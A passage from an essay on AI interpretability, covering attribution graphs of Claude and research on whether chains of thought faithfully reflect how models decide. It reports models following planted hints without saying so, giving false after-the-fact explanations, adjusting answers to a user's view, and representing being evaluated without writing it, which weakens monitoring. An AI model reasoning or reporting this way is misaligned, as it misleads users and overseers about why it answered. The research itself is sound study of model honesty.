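The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate a "say Austin" group, and the model outputs "Austin".

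When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers then replaced the middle step. They found the features that stood for California by using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and switching on the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". Swapping in places that are not American states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

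This is good evidence for the middle step. If Claude had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", replacing Texas with California inside it should not have produced Sacramento. The step is also more than the kind of association Boghossian's depressive makes, where one thought sets off another. Texas leads to Austin here only in combination with the request for a capital, much as a MYCIN rule applied only when all its conditions were met.

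The published diagram has nodes for Texas and Austin but none for the premise that Austin is the capital of Texas, which the human argument includes. That knowledge seems to lie in the connections between the features, so the network can apply it without retrieving it as a premise. Such a system would avoid the regress in Carroll's story of the Tortoise. But a doctor could read Rule 037 directly, whereas a researcher has to infer the missing premise from what happens when the features change. We also can't tell from the graph whether Claude takes Texas to support Austin, as Boghossian's condition requires, because the arrows represent only causes.

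The graph also has arrows that run directly from Dallas to Austin. Claude appears to resemble both of Evans's speakers at once, the one who memorised and the one who combined. An accurate trace would therefore have to include the shortcut as well as the reasoning.

A single prompt can't show how often models reason this way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small open models on 20 similar chains of two facts. The models knew nearly all the facts separately, but combined them correctly in only 11 or 12 of the 20 chains when first asked. A typical mistake was to stop at the middle step, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), every model combined two facts correctly when the prompt supplied them, but only 37% to 64% of the time when the model had to recall them.

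*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a network correctly retrieved the middle step but its later layers often did not use it. One explanation, which Lindsey and colleagues also mention, is that the middle step may appear only after the layers that could have used it, because a network runs through its layers once, in a fixed order, to produce each token. MYCIN did not have this problem because its interpreter could go back to any rule at any point.

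### A diagnosis that was not in the prompt

Another case is closer to a MYCIN consultation. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude answered "visual disturbances".

Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, were active inside the model even though the prompt never mentioned it. The pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for its other symptoms, including disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. Features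 for those disorders had also been active in the model.

A doctor who typed WHY would find this answer useful, because it names a diagnosis she can check against the findings and suggests why the question is worth asking. But the prompt was a textbook case. In a harder one, a man had swollen ankles and had become tired and short of breath over a month. Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. In the graph, the symptoms activated the heart failure features, but they contributed only weakly to the features for a blockage. The researchers could not tell whether Claude was comparing the two diagnoses or had reached a good question in some other way. They found that the model generally uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

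### Adding 36 and 59

Children learn at school to add 36 and 59 by a rule. Six and nine make fifteen, so they write 5 and carry 1, and then three, five and one make nine. Claude also answers 95, but Ameisen and colleagues found no such procedure in their graph of its computation.

One route through the graph approximates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. Another route computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Of the numbers closest to 92, only 95 ends in 5, so the two routes together determine the answer. A third route, of intermediate precision, also contributes.

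The lookup feature is there because of a limit on what a single feature can compute. A feature adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose one feature had to recognise every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Its totals would satisfy

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate the feature, the left side is positive. At least one total on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs.

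Experiments on Claude supported the two-route account. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98. The first digit was still 9, and the last digit was 8, as 9 + 9 would give. The pattern is not perfect, since suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the rough-size route but not the last-digit route.

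The lookup feature also operates in texts that contain no sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. One mechanism produces the right final digit in very different settings, which makes it a better candidate for a rule in Davies's sense than anything in the Dallas graph. But the rule covers only one entry in an addition table, and the graph contains no rule for addition as a whole.

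The last-digit route is sound arithmetic, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The route that estimates the sum is less like an argument. A person could use an estimate of 92 to choose 95 over 85, but would need some reason to think the estimate was off by less than five, and the graph contains no such reason. Training made the estimates accurate enough, and Claude gives the right answer to every sum of two numbers below 100 in the team's test. That record is a reason to trust the answer, but is not part of the steps that produced it.

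The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, so the reply was false. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights. Claude's account doesn't explain how it produced 95, but it would still justify the answer, because anyone can check each step. Claude also gave this account after answering. A model that writes out its steps before answering might use them, and finding out whether it does requires separate tests.

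### What the graphs leave out

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues took most of their other measurements on a smaller research model with 18 layers. Without the repairs for individual prompts, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. In one graph, which showed the repaired version completing a sentence with "telephone", about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt. The rest came from error nodes, which have no interpretation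 and no arrows leading into them. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

The repairs make the outputs match, but the replacement model may still reach them differently. The researchers compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of suppressing the first feature in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. They also made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Graphs are therefore more trustworthy about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

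Some of the experiments are also weaker tests than they appear, because the way the researchers intervene makes it nearly certain that suppressing one feature will weaken the features it directly affects. The drop in the Texas features when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features is therefore weaker evidence than Claude's switch to answering Sacramento. The researchers often have to push features well below zero, or far above their normal activity, to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

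The graph also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude chose B. The graph attributed this choice to a feature that marked B as the correct option, but contained nothing about how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. A doctor who received such a trace would not learn why the program had marked a diagnosis as correct.

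### Does the substitute take the same steps?

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a more specific danger, that a cross-layer transcoder can leave out a step the network performs. Suppose a network computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A feature in the transcoder can contribute to every later layer, so a single feature for A can supply the output of both layers. The transcoder then needs no feature for B, and leaving it out lowers the penalty on feature activity. The paper demonstrates this omission in a small logical network whose true steps were known, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

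Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the effect themselves. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder that worked one layer at a time produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. Collapsing the chain makes the graph easier to read, but it can hide features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other.

The criticism casts more doubt on the Dallas graph's direct arrows from Dallas to Austin than on its Texas step. The transcoder would produce such arrows if it had merged part of the two-step route into a single step. The Texas step is fairly secure, because the transcoder tends to drop such steps and because swapping this one for another changed Claude's own answer.

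A rule also has to cover many cases, while an attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. The weights between features stay the same for every prompt, so they could study those instead, but many large weights connect features that are never active together. They corrected for this by giving more importance to features that are often active together. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, the corrected connections then depend on the texts used to count how often that happens.

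Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for lasting mechanisms by a different method, across six tasks and five models. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, they found much the same circuit each time they examined the same task. But disabling another task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as disabling its own. Circuits built from individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but varied much more within a task. By Davies's standard, the large circuits failed because disabling them also disturbed other tasks, and the small ones tended not to cover all the cases of their own task.

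Despite these problems, other groups have taken up attribution graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode collaborated on replications and extensions, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses similar graphs to study whether the open Qwen-3 models plan ahead. In discussing the joint work, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of models to biology, because nobody deliberately programmed the mechanisms. Unlike Swartout's users, a researcher who is unsure what a feature is for has no programmer to ask.

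Researchers may not need a substitute model. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that neurons arbitrarily mix unrelated concepts. In an early image model, almost no neuron in the last layer seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He reports that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are now understandable, though he presents his overall view as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could draw their graphs from the model's own parts, without having to check whether a substitute matched it. They would still have to show by experiment which neurons drove a given answer.

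### Anthropic changes its priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original goal of fully understanding how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

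One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. People who monitor a model by reading what it writes may miss more as a result, so tools for looking inside it are more urgent, even if they give only a partial account. The team also needs to investigate specific incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on real computers, and these investigations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted.

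One newer tool produces written descriptions instead of a graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this in its output. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked these cases by other methods.

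Such a description is much easier to read than an attribution graph, but it covers the activity at only one point and omits the graph's arrows. A doctor could learn from it that the network was representing preeclampsia. To find out whether that was why the network asked about her patient's eyesight, someone would still have to suppress the representation and see whether the question changed.

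## Is a language model's written reasoning a trace of how it decided?

Many language models write out steps in plain words before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks much more like a MYCIN printout than an attribution graph does. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm might write that it needs the third side, that 5² + 12² = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the sides add up to 30 cm. Anyone can check these steps line by line. They also come before the answer, whereas Claude gave its false explanation about carrying the 1 after it had answered.

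There is good reason to think the written reasoning affects the answer. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each new token it processes the prompt and everything it has written so far. When it writes "30 cm", its input already includes "13 cm". If a result comes too late in one pass through the layers to be used in that pass, the model can write it down and use it in the next one.

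But the prompt is still among the inputs too, so information can reach the answer in two ways:

prompt → written steps → answer

prompt → answer

If the model uses only the second route, the written steps have no effect on the answer, however sensible they look. The model can also use both routes at once. A language model's design doesn't guarantee that a sentence about the third side is connected to the computation that yields 30, so researchers have to test whether it is.

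### Testing a chain of thought

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to choose among four groups of bacteria. The prompt describes a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, from a patient who fell ill at home. The model writes that the stain and shape narrow the choice to two groups, that growing with or without oxygen is typical of the Enterobacteriaceae, and that an infection caught at home makes *Pseudomonas* less likely. It then answers "Enterobacteriaceae".

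In the most common test, researchers ask the question again with a one-sentence hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is *Pseudomonas*. If the model now answers "Pseudomonas", the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different. The researchers then read the model's new reasoning. If it covers only bacteriology, it has left out the hint that probably changed the answer.

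Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. For one hint, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recounts that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

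In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by altering the chain itself. In one test, called early answering, researchers cut the chain short, say after the sentence about stain and shape, and make the model answer at once. If it still answers "Enterobacteriaceae", it didn't need the rest. In a second test, they insert a mistake, such as a sentence saying that this pattern of growth is typical of *Pseudomonas*, and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model either did not rely on that sentence or corrected for it. In a third test, they reword the chain while keeping its meaning. If that changes the answer, the exact wording affected the result in a way that a reader who understood only the meaning would miss.

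According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), early answering tests whether a model needs its chain of thought, while inserting a mistake tests whether the chain constrains what follows even when it is wrong. Lanham's team found that the chain's influence varied substantially across tasks, so the same model can depend on its written steps for some questions but not others.

Another test uses counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of the question. *Position* (2026) describes a version that changes the factor presented as decisive in the chain. In the hospital example, the chain included falling ill at home as evidence against *Pseudomonas*, so the researchers ask about the same patient with an infection caught in hospital. The chain is faithful if the model's answers to both questions match what the chain implies. This test has the advantage of checking the reasons stated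 in the chain, whereas a planted hint checks only for omissions.

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. Barez and colleagues point out that a reworded or damaged chain may be unlike anything the model met in training, so a changed answer may reflect confusion. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. If a model has written "144 = 12 × 12" and someone deletes the line, the model may still give 12 as the square root of 144. It may never have used the line, or it may have used it the first time and then reached the same result another way.

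### How often do chains mention the hint?

Developers train reasoning models by trial and error to write long chains of reasoning before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether this reasoning mentions hints planted in the questions. They used six kinds of hint and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

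In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. The model switched to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, and Young checked only those chains for an acknowledgement. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of them presented the answer as depending on the hint, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

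DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen's team. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model. Young also scored the same chains a second way, which showed that the standard makes a difference. This method accepted any chain that matched key phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

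| Hint | What it told the model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | A Stanford expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag in the prompt lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
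| Unauthorised access | Somebody obtained this from the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two scores for the professor hint are far apart, presumably because many chains mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. A doctor reading such a chain would learn that the model had processed the hint, but could easily think the bacteriology had determined the answer.

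Reasoning models also write a shorter response for the user after the chain. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only the response may therefore miss an influence mentioned in the chain.

At first sight, another set of models did much worse in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026). In December 2025, Mehta ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. When given ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7%).

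That percentage covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one trial, the question was what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly chose "Gross Domestic Product" and did not mention the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, but an explanation need not list things that made no difference. A better measure is how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it. Mehta's counts include 382 such cases, all from the 3,819 trials without an explicit instruction to report hints, or about one in ten of those trials.

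When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left it out. But the question was leading, and another of Mehta's experiments shows that such replies may be unreliable. Models told to look for hints reported one in 68.2% of trials that had none. In a further experiment, the same instructions lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, so simply telling a model to disclose what influenced it is a poor remedy.

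### Is an incomplete chain unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They were responding to how often researchers treat chains of thought as a way of interpreting the model. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did this, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine.

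Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must be sound by the standards of the subject, the answer must causally depend on them, and they must include everything causally relevant to the answer. Planted hints reveal failures of the last condition, but the researchers also collect cases in which the answer doesn't follow from the steps. A model may calculate the third side of a triangle as 16 cm, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and get the right perimeter without ever correcting itself. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have used something else. In other experiments, models solved certain problems better when they could produce meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering. Some of the benefit of a chain may therefore come from the extra computation, regardless of what is written.

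They argue that these failures occur because the network processes information along many routes at once, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59, while a written argument presents one step after another. A single narrative can describe at most one of these routes, so it may omit others that affected the answer.

The evidence shows that a fluent chain of thought is not necessarily an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness is less helpful, because it also requires the reasoning to be sound. Suppose a model chooses the longest option on a test because it is the longest, and writes exactly that. The chain matches the process but gives a bad reason for the answer. Under their definition, the chain is unfaithful, although it is what someone investigating the model would want to read. It is clearer to use "faithfulness" only for the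 match between the chain and the process, and to treat soundness as a separate question about justification.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the definition's other requirement, completeness. Any short account of a computation spread over a whole network has to leave things out. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because what it includes may still describe the process accurately.

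They first reproduced the discouraging result with three small models, which followed planted hints on multi-step questions but did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the resulting chains. They then tested the same chains in two other ways. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint, so in those cases the model had been using its chain. In the other test, they trained the model to forget the content of a single step and checked whether its answer changed when it wrote no chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it.

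Both tests use weak criteria for faithfulness. The first shows that the text influenced the answer, not that it described the influences correctly, and the second counts a whole chain as faithful if one step passes. Still, they show that a chain can influence the answer even if it doesn't mention a hint.

Zaman and Srivastava next asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They had each model answer the same question 128 times and introduced a measure called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. If *n* chains led to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, then for that question

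faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose 10 chains led to the hinted answer and two of them mention the professor. For a single chain the measure is 0.2. For five chains it is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it came close to 0.9 at 16 chains, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With hints given as metadata or as black squares beside the correct options, extra chains made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a model with no tendency to report the professor would not start doing so in later attempts. They add that if mentions occurred at random, the curves for all the hints should rise similarly.

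This part of their case is weak, because the measure rises with *k* whenever the chance of a mention is above zero. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its chains would also reach about 0.9 after 16 attempts. If it mentioned the metadata in one chain in a thousand, it would reach only 0.016, and that curve would look flat. The results show that gemma can put the professor's influence into words, but not that the chains that omit him are shortened versions of the ones that mention him. A doctor also normally gets one chain, not the best of 16. Lack of space is a doubtful explanation for the omissions Chen's team found, since the chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that included it.

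Their evidence from mediation analysis is better. This method separates the two routes by pairing one version of the question with the chain written for the other. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when the question has no hint and the chain was written without one. The researchers add the hint to the question but keep the old chain, and the probability rises to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. They then remove the hint from the question and substitute the chain that the model wrote when the hint was there. If the probability is now 35%, the hint has an indirect effect of 25 points through the text alone.

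For the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the chains in this experiment did not mention the professor. The hint evidently changed what the models wrote, which in turn changed their answers, so such chains do more than justify an answer the model has already settled on. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which reveals the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

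Written reasoning can influence a model's answer without being a good explanation of it. Suppose an official learns which bidder her minister prefers, writes a memo arguing for that bidder, and is persuaded by her own memo. The memo influenced her decision, and she may have relied on every argument in it, but a losing bidder who read it would not learn why it favoured his rival. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain false. But in these experiments the hint changed the model's answer, and people who ask why a model gave an answer usually want to know what made the difference.

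### Does the information pass through the text?

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to define faithfulness without planting a new hint for every task. They treat it as a question about the two routes, from the prompt *P* to the answer *A* either through the chain *C* or around it. A faithful chain, on their account, has three properties:

- *Sufficiency*: H(*A* | *C*) is low. H measures uncertainty, so someone who has only the chain can tell what the answer will be.
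- *Completeness*: I(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to 0. I measures shared information, so once we have the chain, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer.
- *Necessity*: *A* causally depends on *C*, so changing the chain changes the answer.

The chain in the hospital example is sufficient if another reader would conclude "Enterobacteriaceae" from it. It is incomplete if the professor's opinion can change the answer while the chain stays the same. It is unnecessary if the model would have given the same answer whatever the chain contained. A chain can pass one of these tests and fail another, and only the test for necessity requires an experiment on the chain itself.

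Exact values can't feasibly be computed for a large model, so Jia and colleagues approximate them. One approximation compares the answer's sensitivity to tiny changes in the prompt's tokens with its sensitivity to tiny changes in the chain's tokens. They checked their measures on Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged planted hints 89.4% of the time, and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which did so 54.3% of the time. The sensitivity measures and the uncertainty measure ranked the two models correctly, though this is only a modest success because there were just two models to rank. A measure of how far the answer shifted when the chain was hidden ranked them in the wrong order.

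A chain can also meet the definition without explaining the answer. Suppose the model's entire chain is "The answer is *Pseudomonas*." Anyone can predict the answer from it, the prompt adds nothing further, and the answer may well change if someone edits the name. The chain has all three properties, but these establish only that information went through the text, not that the text shows where the information came from or how it bears on the answer. The official's memo could meet the definition for the same reason.

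### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

A long chain may contain hundreds of steps, and even a doctor who knew the model had used it would want to know which steps had decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's influence in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by restarting the model 50 times from each point in its chain and counting how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if adding it changed that share by more than ten percentage points.

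In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set the problem up incorrectly and should check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Both sentences sound like ordinary second thoughts, but only the later one led the model to a wrong sign.

Steps like this are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps a small Qwen model wrote for one set of mathematics problems. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find them from the text, and even the best got only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task did better on chains that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% mattered on those chains, compared with only 8% to 16% on chains that ended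 in a right answer. All the judges were language models, and human mathematicians might do better, but nothing in the wording of the two second thoughts would obviously help them.

A step with a low score can still be necessary. If a model can reliably work out a long logical expression, it will reach the right answer from any point in the chain, so no step changes its chances, even though it may have to compute every part. The method finds the steps that change the chances of reaching an answer, which is useful for someone asking what led the model to it, but it can't identify every step the answer depends on.

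A hint can make the steps in a model's written reasoning matter less. Du and colleagues gave the small Qwen model 100 everyday moral disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its chains of reasoning contained at least one step that mattered. The share fell to 15% with a hint, because the answer was usually almost certain before the reasoning began.

The network's internal activity may reveal which chains to trust when the text doesn't. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated the activity at each stage of a chain into the words it made the model more likely to produce. They then trained a simple classifier to separate faithful chains from unfaithful ones. On five sets of questions, its average accuracy was about 75% for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. A language model that read only the text scored about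 58%. The classifier learned from chains that other researchers had already labelled, so its results depend on their view of what counts as faithful.

### Training models to write faithful chains

Chen's team found that training that rewards only correct answers improved faithfulness modestly, but the gains then levelled off. Several groups have therefore tried to train for faithfulness directly.

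Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, base the reward on counterfactual inputs. The model answers a question with a planted hint and again without it. A second model reads the hinted question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer without the hint. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the hint's influence, and training favours the new version over the old.

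In tests with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected 12% of the cases in which the hint had an influence. After training, it detected 87%, and it reported an influence that did not exist less than 3% of the time. A model that had merely learned to report an influence every time would have made many more false reports. The training also worked for kinds of hint that were absent from it.

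In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the user adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, the model answered "no" and gave as its reason that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that it would normally say yes but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered "no". The new reasoning explains the answer much better but doesn't justify it any better, because the user's opinion has no bearing on whether the husband had a right to the doughnut.

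The gains were much smaller for changes to the questions other than hints, such as asking about a different mixture or replacing "most" with "least". On these questions the simulator improved by about two percentage points, and for some sets of questions it improved only because the answers had become more predictable. Gains were also smaller for hints against an option, such as a label marking it as incorrect. On a combined score for detecting real influences and avoiding false reports, Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

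Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In their most successful method, only the tokens of the chain contribute directly to updating the network's parameters, which discourages the model from learning shortcuts from prompt to answer. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training did. But the ordinary model's chains became less likely to mention the hint as training went on, while the chains of the model trained with the new method mentioned it about 90% of the time by the looser of two measures. The two models were equally accurate on problems without hints.

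These methods clearly improve what they target, but it is less clear how far the improvement extends. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that each method optimises a particular stand-in for faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other tests. In its experiments, faithfulness in tests that alter the text and in tests that alter the model's parameters were related, but not equally in both directions. A hospital that bought a model trained this way would still need to test it on the influences that matter there, such as a referring doctor's suggested diagnosis or the order of the laboratory results.

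## Can a learned system be made to answer through a derivation that others can check?

Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a language model's written steps determined its answer. They could avoid this by building a system whose answer can come only from steps that a separate program carries out and records.

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) sort AI systems by what a user can learn from them. An *opaque* system gives an output without showing how it was reached, like a commercial program whose owner keeps its workings secret. An *interpretable* system lets the user follow the mathematics from input to output, as anyone can with the bank's three weights. A *comprehensible* system adds words or pictures that help the user connect the two. It might label a photograph "factory" and list the objects it detected, while its mechanism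 stays hidden. A doctor explains a diagnosis to patients in the comprehensible way, by mentioning a few telling results, and to other doctors in the interpretable way, by giving the technical steps from symptoms to diagnosis.

Doran and colleagues think these systems leave most of the explaining to the user. Someone who reads the list of objects still has to work out why they suggest "factory", and two people with different background knowledge may reason differently. The paper therefore proposes a fourth kind of system, called truly explainable, that would produce its own line of reasoning. In their sketch, a reasoning engine combines the system's words with stored knowledge about how things are related, and deduces how those words relate to the decision.

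But in that sketch, the learned model has already made the decision. The engine's deduction could be sound yet unrelated to how the model reached it, like the arguments that Wick and Thompson's program rebuilt for users. To rule this out, the engine has to make the decision itself.

### Letting the engine decide

In *Logic-LM* (2023), an early system of this kind, a language model translated a problem from English into a formal language, a logic engine with no learned parts derived the answer, and a last step translated the answer back into English. The reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", because a fixed algorithm derives the answer. Researchers call such combinations of neural networks and logic neurosymbolic.

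The engine can also print its derivation. In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) added this feature to s(CASP), an engine that works backwards from the question, as MYCIN did. In one of their examples, the program advises a short-sighted patient, Peter, to have a lens implanted in his eye. The printed tree shows why it ruled out the other options. Glasses are impractical because he likes sports, contact lenses are unsuitable because he is afraid to touch his eyes, and he cannot afford laser surgery. The engine deduced that he is short of money because he is a student without rich parents.

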